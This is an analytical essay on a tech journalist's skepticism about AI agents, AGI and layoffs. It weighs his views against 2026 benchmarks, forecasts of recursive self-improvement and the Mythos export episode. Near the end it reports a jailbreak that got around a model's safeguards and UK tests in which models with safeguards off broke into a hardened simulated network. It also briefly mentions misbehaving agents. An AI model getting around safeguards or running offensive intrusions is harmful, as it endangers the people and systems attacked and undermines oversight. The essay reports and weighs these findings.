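Soon after the interview, two large companies released agents that test the rule about money. Meta announced Muse on September 8, 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that it looks like a text-message thread but runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so it can keep working for long periods. According to Kantra's *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent* (2026), Meta says Muse can book travel, negotiate, fill out forms and pay for purchases without constant supervision.

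OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT. In *OpenAI connects the Dots*, Newton (2026) traced the idea to Bill Gates's 2023 prediction that people would soon tell a device what they wanted instead of choosing among apps. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that on December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, and that the agents can buy things through accounts the user connects.

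Google designed Spark to ask the user before it spends money or sends email, according to the company's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026). This safeguard addresses much of Pierce's worry about finances, at least for people who read the request before approving it. It helps much less with priorities, because an agent that wrongly decides an email can wait takes no action that would trigger a request for approval.

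### Setups that "accomplish nothing"

Pierce also doubts the most enthusiastic users of agents are getting much done. Newton asked him about people in Silicon Valley who say a Mac mini in the closet now runs their lives. "It's mostly productivity porn, right?" Pierce replied. He compared them to fans of Notion, the note-taking and planning app, who filled Reddit with gorgeous custom dashboards that "accomplished nothing". Setting up a group of agents feels great, he said, and "does not help you get anything else done".

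Pierce has spent years building elaborate to-do systems and then never looking at the lists, and he admits that new systems don't make him more productive. That experience makes him credible about the pleasure of tinkering, but it may also make him too quick to assume that other people's systems work no better than his. He said there was "absolutely no evidence", in his life or in the lives of people he talks to, that tools for automatically planning a person's time work. People who show off their setups online aren't a fair sample of users either, since someone whose agent files expense reports has little reason to post about it.

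Early enthusiasm for the newer agents doesn't show whether they are useful or just toys. In *OpenAI's Dots*, written for the Apple site MacStories, Voorhees (2026) said he had been using his Dot "more and more" in the days after the launch. An experienced reviewer found it worth returning to, but Pierce would also predict frequent use of a toy in its first week. Telling the two apart requires a record of how long jobs took before and after adopting the agent, including time spent on setup and fixing mistakes.

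### The case for handing over more

Newton offered something closer to such a record, based on using AI to prepare for the interview itself. He already had a good idea of what he wanted to ask, so he wrote a long prompt and came back to a draft outline. He deleted some stupid questions, but many were roughly right. He then had the AI summarize the topics for an email to Pierce. He said the work took about three minutes, down from an hour and a half or two hours. He distinguished this from merely feeling more productive, the distinction Pierce wanted people to make.

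The times are Newton's own estimates, but even half the saving would be worth having every week. His example contradicts Pierce less than it first seems to, because Newton kept most of the judgment for himself by supplying the subject and throwing out the bad questions. He also said that he is "not a big agent guy" and that agents weren't yet working for him, with the possible exception of the coding tool Claude Code.

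Results on the Remote Labor Index are harder to reconcile with Pierce's prediction of repeated failure. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) to test agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Evaluators then judge whether the result is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

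That is a sixteenfold rise in about 13 months, on whole jobs that go well beyond renaming photos. What agents could do in 2025 is no longer a good reason to write them off. But the best agent still fell short on nearly six projects in ten, and in Anthropic's table the company's own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored only about 21 percent. A client who can't tell the good work from the bad would still have to inspect all of it.

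Even a perfect score on the index wouldn't show that an agent can run someone's inbox, because every project in it starts with a brief from a person who has already decided what is worth doing. Pierce's primary inbox came with no brief, so Claude had to work out what he would want done, and he thought it failed at that. He could write some of the brief by telling the agent to put his editor and his children's school first. But his priorities change from day to day, and keeping the instructions up to date would be one more chore.

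### Reliability or judgment

Pierce tends to combine two objections to AI agents, that they don't work well enough now and that people shouldn't hand over judgment at all. Better models can resolve only the first. He told Newton's listeners not to rely on AI to do things for them because "it can't and it won't", and in the same sentence that "you should learn how to do things for yourself". The rise in the Remote Labor Index counts against his forecast about what AI can do, but his advice to learn would hold even if an agent never made a mistake.

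One way to interpret Pierce's warnings about finances and priorities is to ask whether he would object to a person doing the same job. People have long hired accountants to look after their money and assistants to sort their mail. A good assistant learns whose calls matter, asks when unsure and can lose the job over a serious mistake. If he accepts that arrangement, his warnings are about whether an agent deserves the same trust. In that case they apply to agents as they are in 2026, and he should relax them if agents improve enough.

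For priorities, however, "enough" may be a long way off. An agent that learns from someone's behavior can pick up habits the person would rather not have. Azout gave Pierce an example from the AI researcher Ken Stanley, in which a driver turns to look at a car crash and a recommendation algorithm infers that the driver loves car crashes. An email agent could similarly learn that Pierce always answers pushy publicists quickly and put their messages first, even though he wants to break that habit. To do better, it would need information on how he spends his time and how he would like to spend it, which he may not have worked out himself.

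Pierce's objection about understanding also applies to help from people. Newton observed that some podcasters read out whatever their producers hand them, seeing it more or less for the first time on air, and he thought those shows were mostly not great. The producers may be excellent and every fact correct, but the host still doesn't know the material. If Pierce is right that he learns a subject by doing the work, a better agent would only make it easier for him to skip the work he learns from.

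## Present harms and larger AI risk

Pierce usually judges one product at a time, so he rarely has to say how worried people should be about AI as a whole. He came closest in The Vergecast episode *What an AI-designed car looks like* (May 5, 2026), when he and his colleague Hayden Field discussed several weeks of AI news. He argued that waiting for one world-changing moment had made it harder to talk sensibly about AI. The published transcript doesn't name the speakers, but it's mostly clear who is talking because Pierce asks the questions.

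### Upheaval as a sales pitch

Pierce first complained about the marketing, saying that even the people selling AI had promised it would destroy our current way of living and put everyone out of work, and had presented this as terrific news. He thought the pitch had gone badly, and he and Nilay Patel had already discussed the backlash on two Friday shows. The Vergecast's *Why people really hate AI* (2026) covered the gap between the people who make AI products and those who don't want them, or at least don't want to pay for them. The Verge's *The 'AI is inevitable' trap* covered a Stanford study that found AI was improving at many things while more and more people wanted less to do with it.

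Pierce told Field that nearly everyone in the industry now sees AI as mostly business software, because that is where the money is. The claim that AI will replace staff is unpopular and sounds threatening to workers, but employers may hear a way to save money, which may be why companies kept making it.

Pierce was also skeptical of the optimistic view of AI. He said OpenAI's Sam Altman had adopted a "Pollyanna-ish" vision in which AI will be amazing for everybody, and asked Field whether it could work. She didn't think so, because people had seen companies promise not to replace creative work and then release tools that did. She said the question strangers most often asked her, even at a bachelorette party, was whether AI would take their jobs.

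### AGI as a moment

Pierce had made fun of AGI before. In *God will be declared by a panel of experts*, as OpenAI completed a long restructuring, he asked what the term means and who decides that AGI has arrived. The answer had commercial consequences because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained a clause about AGI. By the May episode, a new deal had removed that clause. Field said the concept was slowly dying as companies replaced it with terms of their own. She said that, by the usual definition, AGI was already here in some ways and very far off in others.

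Pierce was glad to see the idea go that everyone was building toward a single moment. He said he hadn't fully realized until that week how much the discussion had assumed it. He argued that people naturally find AI terrifying if they expect to go to sleep one night and wake up in a different world, but that, judging by centuries of technological progress, "that's not how anything works". Without that expectation, he said, people could discuss AI more rationally, as a technology that gets better and starts to do new things.

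Pierce is right that a milestone nobody can define is a poor basis for a contract or a fear. But AI could still change things too fast even if there is no single moment when everything changes. A transformation that took 18 months, for example, could be too fast for a court, a school or a 50-year-old bookkeeper who has to retrain.

Pierce was also too early in declaring the idea gone. He told Field that nobody wanted to call this moment the singularity, because in movies that means the end of the world. In August, Altman announced that we are already in "the Singularity", according to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), and Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg published long posts about "superhuman AI". But a singularity that is already under way is different from the overnight transformation Pierce was mocking.

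### Do distant fears distract from present harms?

Field then argued that powerful people often direct fear toward something far off and away from what a technology is doing now. She hoped that with less attention on AGI, researchers would look harder at whom AI affects today, including vulnerable populations and minorities. Pierce called this "a really good point" and said that talking about the future lets a person "off the hook for what's happening right now". He had made a similar complaint about gadget companies that respond to current faults by promising an update next summer.

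The argument is strongest when applied to funding, because a grant spent on one cause can't be spent on another. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, from Into AI Safety, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that poor arguments about a coming singularity had redirected hundreds of millions in funding away from proven interventions. He would rather people worked on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism.

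Attention can more easily cover both present harms and larger AI risks. In October 2026 Casey Newton and Kevin Roose launched an AI podcast with an approach they call "AI realism" (Newton and Roose, 2026, *Introducing Machine Gods*). Their first episode covered misbehaving AI agents, the government's response, and a knockoff of Roose's book that was taking sales from it on Amazon.

Companies can also gain by playing down fears about AI. Platformer criticized a Zuckerberg manifesto for treating AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the pressing question is whether people can control the systems they are building. Zuckerberg's company, Meta, had created four political action committees to fight state-level AI regulation and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. Anyone who discounts a warning because it suits the speaker should discount such reassurance too, though the speaker's motive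 doesn't settle whether either claim is true.

Some larger risks are near-term. A few minutes before making her argument, Field had predicted that within six months to a year, another lab would probably release for free a model as good at finding security holes as Anthropic's Mythos.

### Recorders, privacy and AI friends

Pierce's coverage of present harms is mostly practical. On his Tuesday shows in early 2025, guests explained how to protect personal data at a border and how to think about the privacy of Chinese apps such as TikTok and DeepSeek. That May, he and Victoria Song discussed always-on AI voice recorders such as Bee, which both had been testing. The Verge described the episode as partly about why AI will struggle to work out what matters in people's lives. Pierce later ran into the same problem with his inbox.

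A recorder worn on the wrist, however, may pose the greatest risk to someone who never bought one. The owner chose the device and could have read the terms, but a colleague across the table may not even know it is listening. This risk is hard to catch in a product review because the reviewer is the owner. Pierce's most vivid privacy complaints have likewise been about his own data, such as the passwords he typed into Rabbit's browser and the family records Google's Spark went through.

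AI companions raise a different problem. In *Our hottest takes on AI's wild summer*, from September 2025, Pierce (2025) introduced a debate with Field about the merits of AI friends and the phrase "ChatGPT told me". His later advice not to treat AI as a replacement for family suggests some wariness. No comment by him on chatbots and self-harm has turned up, though he hosts so many hours of audio that he may well have made one. If he hasn't, that is a serious omission for someone who writes about consumer harm. His method would make the omission more likely, because a healthy adult testing a chatbot for a week is unlikely to see how it responds to someone in crisis.

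### Layoffs and jobs that never appeared

A listener named Paul asked the May show whether companies laying people off because of AI have worked out if it pays, or whether AI is an excuse for having hired too many people during the pandemic. Field didn't think there had been enough research. She mentioned a few studies in which some of the heaviest AI users, including engineers, felt more productive than they were. She also expected companies to rehire some people, because the remaining employees have to do their own jobs while supervising AI that does their former colleagues' work.

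Pierce thought both explanations were true. He recalled that when Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company, laid people off, the first reaction was to ask how the company had become so enormous. During the pandemic, he said, companies hired as if everyone would stay home forever, in what he called an "AGI-style moment". Now an executive can say "efficiency" to shareholders, fire a lot of people and watch the stock go up. He believed some of the AI efficiencies were real, but that it was easy to hide all the other reasons for layoffs behind them.

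In July, Pierce told Platformer that "everybody should stop firing their workers" and hire more smart people instead. He called a workless life on a universal basic income ridiculous. AI might "cut off the bottom of the pyramid" of work, he said, leaving people with more interesting things to do than turning paragraphs into PowerPoint slides.

In November the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US published a report that complicates this account. As Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), they found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than there would have been if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from people employers never hired, and they named AI as a possible cause.

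Overhiring explains at most part of the decline. Undoing a hiring spree should bring employment back to its old trend, but employment is well below that trend. AI can't easily explain the start of the decline either, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few companies could have replaced anyone with it. Pierce's answer of "both" is therefore reasonable, though there is probably another cause too.

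Pierce and Paul missed that the main harm may be the loss of entry-level work through which people learn a trade, rather than layoffs. Pierce had heard this better account earlier in the same episode from the automotive journalist Tim Stevens. Stevens said AI at General Motors can turn a designer's sketches into a 3D model in five minutes, a job that used to take a couple of weeks. Studios give that sort of job to new recruits. Carmakers told Stevens that they didn't plan to cut staff, but he worried about how anyone would enter the profession. Pierce agreed that AI could take away the chance to learn a trade by being near people who practice it.

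That fits badly with his July hope of cutting off the bottom of the pyramid, because beginners start there. If people learn by doing the work, as Pierce says of his own research, a junior analyst probably learns something from making the dull slides.

### The case for abrupt change

Pierce said of sudden transformation, "that's not how this is ever gonna work". The best argument against him is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research. A lab with a system capable of this could run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night. The copies would help design a better system, which would do the next round of research faster, and so on. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but each round still had to wait for people. If AI removes that wait, centuries of technological progress are a much weaker guide to how fast change can come.

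In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, all the authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

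The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recounted an objection that Pierce might have made. A reader asked whether he had a real job where he used AI all day, because the reader did and wasn't seeing anything like this. Patel largely accepted the observation. He had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they can't learn as people do, and he thinks it is totally wrong to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on what AI does inside a few labs, so an AI that ruins Pierce's inbox is weak evidence against it.

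Skeptics of a quick explosion don't rule it out either. In November Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, debated the researcher Ege Erdil. According to Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they differed mainly over the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil put it at around 20 percent and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Both thought civilization needed a plan. Pierce's "ever" implies a chance of about zero, and history alone can't justify that much confidence.

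These are still forecasts. A speedup at one lab suggests the loop may have started, but it could stall if experiments need more chips than anyone has, or if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

### Fast technology, slow institutions

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a more careful version of what Pierce seems to believe. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organizations will determine how quickly it has effects. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had argued on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for people to use them as a road map.

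In Stevens' car story, for example, a step that took two weeks now takes five minutes, yet carmakers hope only to cut the whole process from five or six years to perhaps three, because they still have to shape clay models, book wind tunnels and crash-test cars. Much of the disagreement about abrupt change is about whether AI research can speed up as much as that one step or only as much as the whole process. AI research doesn't need physical prototypes, but training runs take time and chips.

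Kapoor and his coauthors take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which matches Pierce's experience with files and email. But they want institutions to reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Pierce wants people to calm down and talk about AI as they would any other technology, which is sensible but leaves out such preparation.

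### Mythos, seven months on

Mythos was the closest thing to a frightening AI model when Pierce and Field spoke. Anthropic had given it only to selected organizations so that they could fix their systems. Field explained that it could search a network and report weaknesses nobody had asked about, while some competing models had to be told what to look for. She didn't think it was worth being terrified of, but she said it would be a big threat if someone released it with no guardrails.

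Pierce joked about how quickly OpenAI and others had announced that they had world-ending models too, and concluded that Mythos was "probably not the end of the world". More importantly, he warned that no company keeps its lead for long, so people with "less scruples" would very quickly start releasing similar models to everybody.

On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complied by cutting off every customer, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (2026), in which Stamos, a security expert, argued against the ban. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that customers regained access on July 1.

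The order shows that officials were alarmed, but it doesn't show that the models were dangerous. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the jailbreak demonstration cited for the order, in which someone got around the model's safeguards, didn't prove the claimed threat. The government had also been feuding with Anthropic for months. Field discussed the dispute in The Vergecast's *The Mythos mess and your AI questions, answered*, whose notes left open whether Fable 5 was too risky for the public. The government's letter did change things for customers overnight.

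The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, produced much better evidence on December 1. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no planted way in, so the models did original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, when an early version of Mythos did.

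The test was in some ways easier than a real attack because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result still supports Pierce's remark about leads, since OpenAI had gone well past what Mythos could do in April. It doesn't yet support his warning about scruples, because ordinary customers get these models with safeguards on. The danger he and Field described would come from a comparable model that anyone can download and whose safeguards they can remove. Field's estimated window for such a model runs until May 2027.

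A criminal with $168 and a capable model could do severe damage even if AI never improves itself, so Pierce's case against a single AGI moment is no reason to worry less about cyberattacks. The break-ins show very fast progress on a task where the attacker can tell at once whether it worked, which is where Kapoor and his coauthors would expect it. They don't show that a takeoff is coming. Better evidence for that would be AI research getting faster and faster because AI was doing it.

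No known remark by Pierce since September 2026 revises his May argument. In The Vergecast's October 19 episode, *Why your favorite creator is building an app* (2026), he talked with the video creator Stephen Robles about making apps and how AI has changed that work. His November show with Nilay Patel covered agents and email. The podcast releases a new episode every weekday, so he may have returned to the subject elsewhere. He made the May argument before the export order, the British test results and the November forecasts.
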